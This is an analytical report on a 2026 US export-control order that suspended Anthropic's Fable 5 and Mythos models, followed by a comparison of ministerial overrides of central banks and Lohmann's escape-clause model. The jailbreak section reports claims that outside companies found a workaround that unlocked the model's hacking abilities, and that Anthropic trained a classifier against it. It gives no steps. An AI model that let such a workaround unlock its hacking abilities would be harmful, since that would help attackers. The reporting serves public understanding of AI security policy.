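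The letter therefore affected more than the two models. Pre-release testing is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, but Anthropic now had to consider that the department might treat a refusal to cooperate as a reason to restore the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

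### The legal mechanism

The bureau normally controls exports through published lists and rules. In an is-informed letter, officials instead tell one company that specified exports now need a licence. The requirement binds the company at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a regulation. The bureau has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment to stop sales to China, and it does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

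Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power over emerging technologies before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

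The order could cover Anthropic's own offices because sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export".

Neither provision fits the whole order well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick required a licence for every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but identified no precedent for such a broad requirement on those grounds. The department could argue that a spy can pose as a customer in a friendly country, but that argument would apply to nearly any online service.

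Section 4817 has no such list of countries, but section 4817(b)(2)(B) sets out an interagency and public notice process. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that process before it treated the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not require one. That may be true of letters under section 744.22, but it does not explain how the department met the conditions of section 4817.

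### Is a model technology, and is access an export?

Even if Lutnick chose suitable provisions, they apply only to items and transactions that export law covers. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of a commodity, software or other technology. A model's weights fit this definition best. The Biden administration imposed export controls on certain weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

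A control on weights would mainly have affected foreign employees who work with the weights directly, because ordinary users never receive them.

Rozenshtein raised the possibility that the model's answers might count as technology instead, since an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack could be information necessary for using a controlled hacking tool. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replied that Lutnick had restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and had not identified any controlled item that the answers would help someone build or use.

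Using a model remotely is also probably not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, the bureau said that giving customers remote access to cloud software is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years. In 2016 the bureau added that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

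The government's best reply is that rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing, so access may give away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat with Fable a controlled release.

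In January 2026, the House passed a bill to close this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked this power. That is some evidence against the order, but legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. The bill would also leave open whether a model is a controlled item. The bureau issued a rule in November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips and servers (Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026)), but the rule does not cover models.

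Rozenshtein judged the legal framework at least "facially plausible" on 15 June, when he had to infer the legal basis from Anthropic's description. The more sceptical analyses, written after Bloomberg had published the letter, criticise its actual terms and make the stronger case. The department could probably have defended a control on exporting the weights, but it had much less support for treating every foreign user's conversation as an export.

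Other routes had problems too. The law behind US economic sanctions covers some cloud services, but it protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggested that the bureau could publish a technical threshold for all models of concern in a holding category on its control list. Developers would then know whether their models were covered, but officials would first have to set the threshold.

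### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, so the legal challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models. It is American, but its software team includes Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, asking the judge to set the order aside.

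Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. Legion called the harm "existential", saying it could not regain the competitive position it lost during a suspension.

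The court never decided these questions because Legion dropped the case after the department lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. An order that lasts 18 days can easily end before a judge rules on it, so the department remains free to use the same theory again.

### How the facts became public

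The government does not publish is-informed letters, and it did not announce this one. Anthropic announced it on the evening it arrived, when the company had to explain to customers why the models had disappeared. The White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment that night (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). Most later information came from Anthropic, unnamed officials or copies of letters that reporters obtained.

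| What became public | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The order and its main terms | 12 June | Anthropic's post and a report by Axios |
| A named adviser's account of the reasons | 13–14 June | David Sacks's post on X |
| The legal grounds | 15 June | A copy of the letter seen by Reuters |
| The full letter | 16 June | Bloomberg |
| The partial exemption | 26 June | Semafor, from the second letter, and an announcement by Anthropic |
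| The withdrawal | 30 June | Lutnick's post on X, then Anthropic's statement |
| The conditions in the last letter | 30 June | A copy viewed by Frenkel and Swanson |
| The lack of an interagency review | July | Kessler's testimony to the House |

Officials gave several reasons for the order. On the first evening, an unnamed official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that Anthropic had declined to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official expected the models to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks.

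Over the weekend David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had jailbroken Fable and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had then reluctantly imposed the controls, and he hoped Fable would return once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarised his post.

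In the letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but gave no supporting facts. Officials had worried about China before. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that they had considered export controls a few weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, but held off when Anthropic revoked that access. At the July hearing, Kessler said only that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call".

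These reasons are compatible, but they imply different ways to end the order. Anthropic could fix the jailbreak, but it could only wait for the government to strengthen its defences. If the concern was Chinese intelligence, a better check on customers might have been enough. The four House members asked Lutnick which criteria he would use to lift the restrictions. When he lifted them, he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" in his post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), but he did not explain what had changed in that evaluation.

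### Whether the jailbreak justified the order

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, it found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, even its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. It supported the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent process.

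Officials described a more serious flaw. According to Fox Business, they claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities. If so, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would not address the flaw.

The public evidence favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. The government did not restrict OpenAI's leading models, despite their comparable abilities. It also let Fable return after Anthropic had trained a classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. That would have been a weak remedy if outsiders could unlock everything Mythos can do.

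The best case for the order is that a government that waits for proof may act too late, whoever was right about the jailbreak. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that nobody can "un-export" an ability once it has spread. The paper contrasts two ways to decide when to restrict a model. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether the model gives an adversary abilities not already available elsewhere. Under a capability-based approach, they act whenever it has a dangerous ability. Hoefer favours neither outright.

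On 12 June officials had a warning from a company that had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and so had little reason to exaggerate. Testing the claim properly would take more than a day. They could restore the model later, but they could not take back an exploit once an attacker had it. An is-informed letter let them act immediately, and they used it only after asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

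This is a good argument for a few days' pause while experts checked Amazon's findings. It is a weaker argument for keeping Fable offline for more than two weeks, because Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials by 15 June and could show them what other models did with the same prompts. The suspension also had a security downside. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that the order kept the models from allied governments just when those governments were supposed to use them for cyber defence.

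The argument for a pause also fits poorly with an order that restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied while keeping Fable available to every American, with the jailbreak unfixed. An American criminal could then have used a technique that officials considered too dangerous to leave available to an ally's cyber defenders.

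## Ministerial directions to central banks

The US government adapted export rules to restrict Anthropic's models, but some legislatures have written laws specifically for ministers' orders to central banks. Central banks set interest rates and lend to banks in trouble, and in most rich democracies they do so without day-to-day instructions from the government. But several countries give ministers an override, a direction that replaces a decision the law otherwise leaves to an independent body.

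### Why central banks are independent, and why ministers keep a way to overrule them

A government facing an election can gain from low interest rates, which raise spending and employment fairly quickly, while the inflation they cause tends to arrive later. Firms and workers learn to expect this, so they raise prices and wage demands in advance. The result is higher inflation and little lasting gain in jobs. Economists call this the time-consistency problem because a government that sincerely promises low inflation today will want to break the promise later.

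*Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020) traces economists' proposals for central bank design. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff suggested that governments appoint a "conservative central banker", one predisposed to keep inflation low. In 1994 Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished goal independence, where a bank chooses its own aims, from instrument independence, where it chooses only how to reach them. They favoured the latter, and Britain adopted it a few years later. The government sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it.

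Legislatures have kept overrides mainly because voters cannot remove a central banker. Interest rates affect mortgages and jobs, and in a war or a financial collapse another goal may have to take priority over stable prices. Another reason is that taxpayers may bear the losses when a central bank rescues a failing lender. George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, argued in 2012 that in such a crisis the elected minister should have both the responsibility and the power.

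The European Union's treaties forbid governments from instructing the European Central Bank or the central banks of member states, and no member state can repeal that rule alone.

### Britain's broad power of 1946

Parliament brought the Bank of England into public ownership with the *Bank of England Act 1946*. Section 4(1) lets the Treasury give the Bank any directions it thinks "necessary in the public interest" after consulting the Governor. Parliament did not define the public interest, limit how long a direction could last or reserve a vote for itself. As Salib and Skinner point out, the consultation need not be in writing, so a telephone call might be enough.

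The Treasury also has no duty to tell Parliament or the public about a direction. When an MP raised this in 1945, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Hugh Dalton, replied that he expected most directions to be public, but wanted to be able to keep one secret during war or serious international tension.

Section 4 also covers private banks. The Bank of England may make requests of them in the public interest, though not about a particular customer, and may direct them to comply if the Treasury authorises it. The Treasury must first let the private bank put its case. Under the original version of the Act, the Official Secrets Acts applied to a direction to a private bank only if the Treasury certified that the direction had to stay secret. Parliament repealed the secrecy clause in 1989.

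Dalton had also wanted a clause that would have let the Bank regulate what kinds of assets private banks held. *A balancing act in public ownership* (Hewitt, 2026) describes how the Governor, Thomas Catto, persuaded him to drop it. Catto argued that voters had approved public ownership of one bank, not public control of all of them.

According to Osborne, no Chancellor had used the power by 2011, and Hewitt, a Bank official writing in a personal capacity, reports that this was still true in 2026. Outsiders have to rely on the government's account, because the Treasury could in principle have given a direction without announcing it. Hewitt suggests that having such a power as a last resort may have helped to secure the Bank's independence.

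However, the section 4 power to issue directions determined who set interest rates, even though no one used it. Until 1998 the Chancellor set rates on the Bank's advice, and Salib and Skinner explain that section 4 guaranteed he would win any disagreement. The Bank had no reason to force him to issue a direction that it would have had to obey.

The power was less helpful in a crisis. In autumn 2007 Chancellor Alistair Darling thought the Bank was too slow to lend to banks that were short of cash, and he asked officials whether he could order it to act. They advised that this "might be legally possible". Darling decided against it because a public row with the Governor, Mervyn King, would have been disastrous at that moment. The Act did not require the government to publicise such an order, but Treasury officials recognised that it could not have stayed secret for long.

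Parliament has since narrowed section 4. In 1998 it barred the Treasury from issuing directions about monetary policy, in 2017 about the supervision of individual banks and insurers, and in 2024 about the regulation of certain firms that clear and settle financial trades. The Treasury could still issue directions about banknotes or the custody of gold.

### The narrower powers of 1998 and 2012

When Tony Blair's government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, it kept a much narrower power to override it. Section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998, in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), allows a direction only if the Treasury is satisfied that it is required in the public interest and by "extreme economic circumstances". The Treasury must consult the Governor, make the direction by formal order, and lay the order before Parliament.

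The order can take effect at once, but it lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. The count pauses while Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or while either House is adjourned for more than four days, so an order made before a long recess could run for well over a month without a vote. A separate three-month limit keeps running during these breaks. The section does not stop the Treasury from making a second order when the first expires.

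While an order is in force, the Bank's normal monetary policy objectives do not apply. Those objectives, quoted in *The BoE statutory monetary policy objectives*, are to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. Suspending them means the Bank does not have to obey a direction and a conflicting statutory duty at the same time.

Parliament left "extreme economic circumstances" undefined. During the debates, MPs asked a Treasury minister whether crises of the previous 25 years would have qualified. She thought Britain's forced exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would not have, but a war that disrupted oil supplies might. A court would probably defer to the Treasury's judgment, because the law requires only that the Treasury be satisfied that the condition is met. Parliament's vote is therefore a more important check than the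 wording of the condition.

The financial crisis led to another power, in section 61 of the *Financial Services Act 2012*, which covers emergency lending and the handling of failing banks but not interest rates. The Treasury can use it after the Bank has formally warned of a risk to public funds, if the Treasury is satisfied that a direction is needed to deal with a serious threat to financial stability. The Treasury can also use it after committing public money, either on the same ground or to protect the public interest in connection with that money. Section 62 requires the Treasury to consult the Bank first, and the Bank must then report on how it is complying.

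The Treasury must lay the direction and the Bank's reports before Parliament as soon as practicable, unless it considers that publication would be against the public interest. This exception is justified because news that a bank needs emergency money can cause its customers to withdraw their deposits, which would defeat the purpose of the rescue. A memorandum between the Treasury and the Bank limits the exception to covert support operations, and commits the Treasury to immediately telling the chairs of two parliamentary committees in confidence.

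Secrecy under the 2012 Act is meant to be temporary. The Treasury must review its decision from time to time and publish the documents once secrecy is no longer justified, as the official notes to section 63 explain. The Treasury carries out this review itself, which is a weakness. The Act sets no final date for publication, and the memorandum containing the safeguard for the committee chairs is not legally binding.

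A fourth British power lets the Treasury direct financial regulators not to breach the country's international obligations. The Treasury can enforce such a direction through the High Court, where the dispute would probably become public. By 2020 it had not used any of the four powers, according to Salib and Skinner.

### The Coyne affair and Canada's directive

In 1961 Canadian ministers had no power to override the Bank of Canada, and a disagreement about interest rates turned into a campaign to remove its Governor, James Coyne. Coyne had kept money tight while unemployment was high, and he gave speeches criticising the country's reliance on foreign capital. Finance minister Donald Fleming had told Parliament that the Bank, not the government, was responsible for monetary policy. This let him avoid blame for high interest rates but gave him no lawful way to lower them.

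On 30 May 1961 Fleming asked Coyne to resign, about seven months before his term ended. He also objected to a larger pension that the Bank's board had approved for Coyne. Coyne refused and took the dispute to the press. The government then introduced a bill declaring his post vacant, and its majority in the House of Commons passed it without letting him testify before a committee. The Senate, where the opposition Liberals had a majority, heard his evidence and rejected the bill on 13 July. Coyne resigned the same day.

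His successor, Louis Rasminsky, published a statement of principles soon after taking office. Under these principles, the Bank would ordinarily be responsible for monetary policy, but if the government disapproved of the policy, it had the right and the responsibility to direct the Bank to change it. A Governor who could not in good conscience carry out the direction would resign.

Since 1967, section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act has required the finance minister and the Governor to consult regularly. If they still disagree about monetary policy, the minister may, after further consultation and with cabinet approval, give the Governor a written directive in specific terms and for a specified period. The government must publish any directive immediately in the official gazette and lay it before Parliament within 15 days, or soon after Parliament next sits, but no minister has issued one.

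Section 14 closed the gap in responsibility that Fleming had used. A minister who dislikes the Bank's policy can now change it, so a minister who does nothing shares responsibility for it. A directive might not have prevented the quarrel of 1961, which was also about the Governor's speeches and pension, but it would have let the government overrule the Bank's policy without having to devise a way to dismiss the Governor.

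### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's override power also grew out of a dispute between the government and its central bank. In the early 1930s, Treasurer Ted Theodore wanted to increase public spending, but the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend the government money.

Under section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959, the Treasurer and the bank's board must first try to resolve a dispute of this kind by agreement. If they fail, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement of its position. The Treasurer can then recommend that the Governor-General, who acts on ministers' advice, make an order determining the bank's policy. The Treasurer must also tell the bank that the government accepts responsibility for that policy.

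Within 15 sitting days, the Treasurer must give both Houses the order, the government's account of the disagreement and the board's statement. Voters can then compare the two arguments. Section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act requires the directive to be published, but not either side's reasons.

New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act 1989 let ministers replace the bank's objective of price stability with a different economic objective for up to 12 months, through a published order. The minister and the Governor then had to agree on new targets. Ministers could change what the bank was aiming for without choosing the interest rate themselves. A new statute replaced the 1989 Act in 2021.

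As far as the public record goes, no government has used any of the powers in this table.

| Power | Trigger | Consultation | Time limit | Role of parliament | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 1946, section 4 | Public interest | Governor | None | None | No duty |
| UK 1998, section 19 | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | Governor | 3 months | Order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve | Order laid before Parliament |
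| UK 2012, section 61 | Risk to public funds or financial stability | Bank of England | None | Receives the documents | As soon as practicable, but the Treasury can delay it in the public interest |
| Canada, section 14 | Disagreement over monetary policy | Governor | Set in each directive | Receives the directive | Immediately, in the official gazette |
| Australia, section 11 | Failure to agree on policy | Treasurer and board must try to agree | None required | Receives the order and both sides' statements | Within 15 sitting days |
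| New Zealand, 1989 Act | Ministers want a different objective | New targets agreed with the Governor after the order | 12 months | Receives the order | In the official gazette |

### Australia's attempt to repeal its override

In 2023, an independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended that Parliament repeal section 11, and the government included the repeal in a bill. A Senate committee held a public hearing in February 2024, and the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* summarises the evidence.

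Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, argued that no government had ever used the section 11 power and that similar countries had nothing comparable. He added that the power belonged mainly to the executive, so Parliament could still overrule the bank through legislation if section 11 were repealed. He considered it unhealthy to have a power that always led to a confrontation between ministers and the bank. Luke Yeaman of the Australian Treasury told the committee that Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union had no executive override, and that other countries did not generally regard one as best practice.

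Most of the outside witnesses who discussed section 11 wanted to keep it or doubted the need for repeal. Ian Macfarlane, a former Governor of the bank, thought the procedure so politically demanding that governments would use it only in extreme circumstances. He warned that without it, a government in a crisis would push through "hastily put together legislation". Matt Grudnoff of the Australia Institute, a think tank, argued that an elected government should prevail over an unelected board in a serious dispute. His colleague Richard Denniss thought repeal might even make the bank less independent, because ministers without an open procedure could pressure board members in private.

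De Brouwer's comparison with other countries was weak. Canada and Britain have similar institutions to Australia's, and both have overrides for monetary policy. New Zealand, which is on Yeaman's list, included an override in its 1989 Act. The lack of use also proves little, since a power designed for emergencies should rarely be needed.

His point about Parliament was better. Under section 11, an order takes effect on ministers' authority, and Parliament receives the papers afterwards but does not have to approve the order. But this could be fixed without repeal, by adding a vote and a time limit, as Britain had done in 1998.

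The government gave up its plan to repeal section 11 because it needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. In its part on the bank's independence, the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* repeals only subsection 11(1), which had required the board to keep the government informed of its policy. A new section 11A puts similar duties on the bank's new Monetary Policy Board and its Payments System Board. The Treasurer's power to overrule the bank remains, as does the duty to publish both sides' statements. Summaries of the original bill still describe section 11 as abolished.

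### Informal pressure on the Federal Reserve

US law strongly protects the independence of the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve 14-year terms, the president can remove them only "for cause", and the Fed funds itself without money from Congress. The Treasury can direct the regional reserve banks when they act as its agents, and since 2010 it has been able to veto emergency lending programmes for firms that are not banks. The Treasury cannot overrule a decision on interest rates.

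Presidents and Treasury secretaries have influenced those decisions anyway. During the Second World War the Fed held down the interest rate on government bonds at the Treasury's request, and struggled to stop when inflation rose afterwards. In January 1951 President Harry Truman called the Fed's rate-setting committee to the White House. The White House then told the press that the committee had agreed to keep supporting bond prices, which the committee denied in a public letter. In March the Fed and the Treasury announced an agreement, the Fed–Treasury Accord, which released the Fed from the commitment. Officials still treat the Accord as a foundation of the Fed's independence, although it is neither a statute nor a regulation.

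Later outcomes depended heavily on who led the Fed. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson asked whether he could dismiss its chair, William McChesney Martin, and learned that a policy disagreement was not sufficient cause. After the Fed raised rates that December, Johnson summoned Martin to his Texas ranch and, by some accounts, pushed him against a wall, but Martin did not give way.

Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve under President Richard Nixon, usually gave in to presidential pressure. White House recordings show Nixon pressing Burns for easier money before the 1972 election. Nixon's staff also leaked stories that he might enlarge the Fed's board or take more control of monetary policy. In December 1971 Burns told Nixon that the Fed had cut one of its rates, and Nixon urged him to keep pushing his colleagues. High inflation followed, though other causes, such as the 1973 oil shock,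 also contributed. Economists could document the pressure in detail only decades later.

President Donald Trump publicly criticised the Fed's rate rises in 2018 and reportedly discussed dismissing its chair, Jerome Powell. The Fed paused its increases in January 2019, and Powell dined with Trump at the White House in February. Salib and Skinner note this sequence but cannot show that the pressure caused the pause, which the Fed attributed to low inflation and developments in the world economy. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing a Fed governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud. She denied the allegation and sued.

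### Whether an open override protects independence

Salib and Skinner conclude from the comparison that a narrow and open override may make a central bank more independent in practice, even though it makes the bank less independent in law. They observe that governments will try to influence the central bank in a crisis whatever the law says. If no lawful channel exists, officials rely on meetings, phone calls and threats. The public can't tell at the time whether the bank is cooperating or being coerced, and the outcome depends on the personalities involved.

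A statute with a clear trigger, a time limit and a role for the legislature lets the bank respond better to such pressure, by inviting the minister to issue a formal direction and take responsibility for it. If the minister does, the bank, parliament and the courts know the limits of the intervention and when it must end.

A narrow power can also protect ministers from demands to interfere. British MPs have asked the Treasury to use its broad 1946 power to reveal Governors' salaries and to stop Governors from speaking about politics. In 1953 one MP wanted a direction to speed up the printing of banknotes with the Queen's portrait so that they would be ready for her coronation. The Treasury has received far fewer requests to use its narrower powers, because a minister can reply that the legal conditions are not met.

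The Coyne affair supports the argument, since a government without an override tried to remove the Governor. The history of British interest rates before 1998 also supports it, and shows why Salib and Skinner insist that the power be narrow. The Bank knew that the Chancellor could overrule it at any time and for almost any reason, and this was enough to give him control.

But their evidence comes mainly from two countries that differ in many other ways. A Governor of the Bank of England serves a single eight-year term. Only the Bank's own board can initiate a Governor's removal, and only on grounds listed in statute. A Fed chair needs reappointment every four years, and no statute defines "cause" for removal. British parliamentary committees have also obtained minutes of private meetings between the Governor and the Chancellor. Any of these differences could explain why pressure has been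 less effective in Britain since 1998.

Formal powers have not ended informal pressure in Britain either. In 2008 people speculated publicly about whether the government would reappoint Mervyn King, who had clashed with ministers over the financial crisis. The narrow override of 1998 was already law, but it did not protect him. Parliament dealt with that problem separately by making the Governor's term non-renewable. Salib and Skinner argue that overrides reduce improper influence but accept that they cannot rule it out.

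An American override might also have done little to restrain Nixon. He wanted lower rates before an election, and a public order would have exposed his motive. A president in that position will prefer to ask privately, even when a lawful procedure is available, unless the central banker refuses to act without a formal direction. Martin might have used such a procedure to defend himself, but Burns was willing to cooperate and probably would not have.

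The evidence is therefore stronger on how to design an override than on whether to create one. A broad power with no duty to publish gives ministers influence that they never have to acknowledge, as it did in Britain for half a century. Making the power narrow and its use public avoids much of this danger, but it replaces private pressure only if ministers have to use it. A legislature could require this by letting ministers overrule the bank through a published direction and forbidding them to instruct it in any other way. The ban would borrow from the European Union, whose governments have undertaken not to seek to influence central bankers at all.

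## Why a costly public override is seldom used

None of the central bank overrides is known to have been used. This could mean that they make no difference, or that they influence central banks without being used. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), by the economist Susanne Lohmann, presents a mathematical model of the second possibility, in which a government never overrules its central banker but still changes what the banker does.

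### The model

A fixed rule for the money supply would remove the excess inflation caused by the time-consistency problem. But *Independence and Accountability* (Briault, Haldane and King, 1996) explains that it would also rule out any response to a shock such as a jump in oil prices. Rogoff's compromise is a conservative central banker, who keeps inflation lower but does too little to stabilize output after a large shock. Lohmann added an escape clause that lets the government overrule the banker at a fixed cost, c.

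First, the public forms its expectations of inflation and agrees on wages. A shock then hits the economy, and the banker observes it and chooses an inflation rate. Finally, the government either accepts this rate or incurs the loss c and imposes its own.

In a compact version of the model, output is y = π − e − v, where π is inflation, e is the inflation people expected, and v is the size of a harmful shock. Higher inflation than people expected raises output, and the shock lowers it.

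Each side has a loss function, a formula that measures how bad an outcome is for it:

- Government: ½π² + ½(y − k)², plus c if it overrides
- Banker: ½(1 + f)π² + ½(y − k)²

Both sides dislike inflation and want output close to a target, k, which is higher than the economy can sustain. The banker dislikes inflation more, and f measures how much more.

The sum S = k + e + v is fixed by the time the banker acts. The government's loss is smallest when inflation is S/2, and the banker's when it is S/(2 + f), which is closer to zero. The gap d between these two rates is proportional to S, so the two sides disagree most after a large harmful shock.

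The government's loss before any override cost can be written as (π − S/2)² + S²/4. The second term does not depend on inflation, so a policy at distance d from the government's favourite adds d² to the loss. Overriding the banker removes this d² but adds the override cost c, so it is worthwhile only if d² > c, or equivalently d > √c.

The banker can do the same calculation. If the banker's preferred inflation rate is within √c of the government's, the banker can choose it without being overridden. If it is further away, choosing it would provoke an override, and the government would impose its own preferred rate. The banker does better by moving towards the government's rate until the gap is exactly √c, because the government then gains nothing by overriding.

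Geraats (2007), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, derives the same behaviour from slightly different loss functions, under two conditions. A government that is indifferent between overriding the banker's decision and accepting it must accept it, and the banker must know what the government wants. If the banker is unsure, overrides can happen. On this view, an override is a sign that somebody miscalculated. The June 2026 order to Anthropic might be an example, although by one account officials gave the company too little time and detail to work out how much it had to concede.

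Lohmann found that the government does best by setting the cost of an override, c, above zero but not so high that the banker won't give way even in a disaster. If c is zero, the banker has to set the policy the government wants every time, and the excess inflation returns.

### A simplified example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Let f = 2, so the banker always wants half as much inflation as the government, and let c = 4, so the government tolerates a gap of up to 2.

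After a small shock, the government wants inflation of 2 and the banker wants 1. The government would gain (2 − 1)² = 1 and lose 4 by overriding the banker, so the banker can choose 1 without being overridden.

After a large shock, the government wants 6 and the banker wants 3. Overriding would gain the government (6 − 3)² = 9, more than the cost of 4, so the banker can't stay at 3. The banker chooses 4, which reduces the gap to 2 and the gain from overriding to 4, equal to the cost. If the cost c were 9, the banker could stay at 3.

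| Government wants | Banker wants | Cost of overriding | Banker chooses | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The government never overrides the banker in any of these cases, although its influence ranges from none to complete control.

### How an unused power shapes decisions

A record of no overrides is therefore weak evidence about the power's effect. The government and the banker may have agreed, the banker may have given way, or an override may have been too damaging for the government to consider. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know what the banker would have done without the power.

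*Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* (Morris, 2025) argues that threats to use the Treasurer's power to override the Reserve Bank have tended to push the two sides to settle their differences in private. Paul Keating, a former Labor prime minister, once threatened to use it to make the Reserve Bank raise interest rates, and says the threat worked. John Howard, a former Liberal prime minister, also threatened to use it, but to make banks lend in a particular way.

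Keating's account is a politician's description of his own influence, so it deserves some caution. His case also differs from the model in that he wanted tighter policy than the bank did. But the same logic applies whichever side is stricter, as long as the two disagree and the threat is believable.

Something similar can happen to private firms. Glazer and McMillan (1992), in *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*, studied a monopolist that may face regulation. It has a reason to charge less than it could if a lower price makes regulators less likely to step in. Similarly, an AI developer might delay a model or limit who can use it because it expects a government order if it doesn't. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 may have been an example.

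### Publication as a cost to the government

In Lohmann's model, the cost of an override is a number, c, and the model doesn't depend on where that cost comes from. Geraats suggests that an override might lose the government votes or lead people to expect higher inflation. Both costs arise mainly when people find out about the override. A duty to publish overrides should therefore raise c and give the banker more freedom.

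Australia's procedure was designed with this in mind. Morris recounts that Senator William Spooner, explaining the power in 1959, said the government should overrule the central bank only when the disagreement came before Parliament for everyone to see.

A duty to publish can work even if the government never publishes anything, because it makes overrides less attractive. The returns diminish, though, since the gap that the government tolerates before overriding the banker grows with the square root of the cost of an override, c. Raising c from 4 to 16 only doubles the gap, from 2 to 4.

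The argument assumes that publicity hurts the government, but overruling an unpopular body may win votes. If a secret override costs the government 4 and announcing it would bring in support worth 3, publication lowers c from 4 to 1. A banker who starts 3 away from the government then has to move by 2 instead of 1. If the support were worth more than 4, the government would gain from issuing an order even when it agreed with the banker.

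When a government overrules its central bank, lenders who expect more inflation will demand higher interest on government debt, even if voters approve of the decision. Officials who restrict an AI model face no such automatic check. Customers and security experts can protest, as some did in June 2026, but officials can decide to put up with the criticism. David Sacks's public defence of the order against Anthropic suggests that he, at least, thought the administration could win the argument. The public evidence doesn't show whether criticism helped to end the controls.

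A duty to publish overrides also does not cover the threats that make overrides unnecessary. When the banker in the example moves from 3 to 4 under such a threat, the government has issued no order to publish. Publication still helps indirectly, because it makes an override more damaging to the government and so weakens the threat to use one. But this works only if officials have no other threat that would be less damaging for them to carry out.

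Suppose officials could publicly order a developer to change its plans at a cost of 9, or privately threaten its export licences at a cost of 1. A developer 3 away from the government's position could ignore the threat of a public order. But it would still move until the gap was 1 if losing the licences would hurt it more than giving way. Raising the cost of the public order from 9 to 90 would make no difference. A publication rule therefore protects a developer only to the extent that the law also exposes or blocks private pressure.

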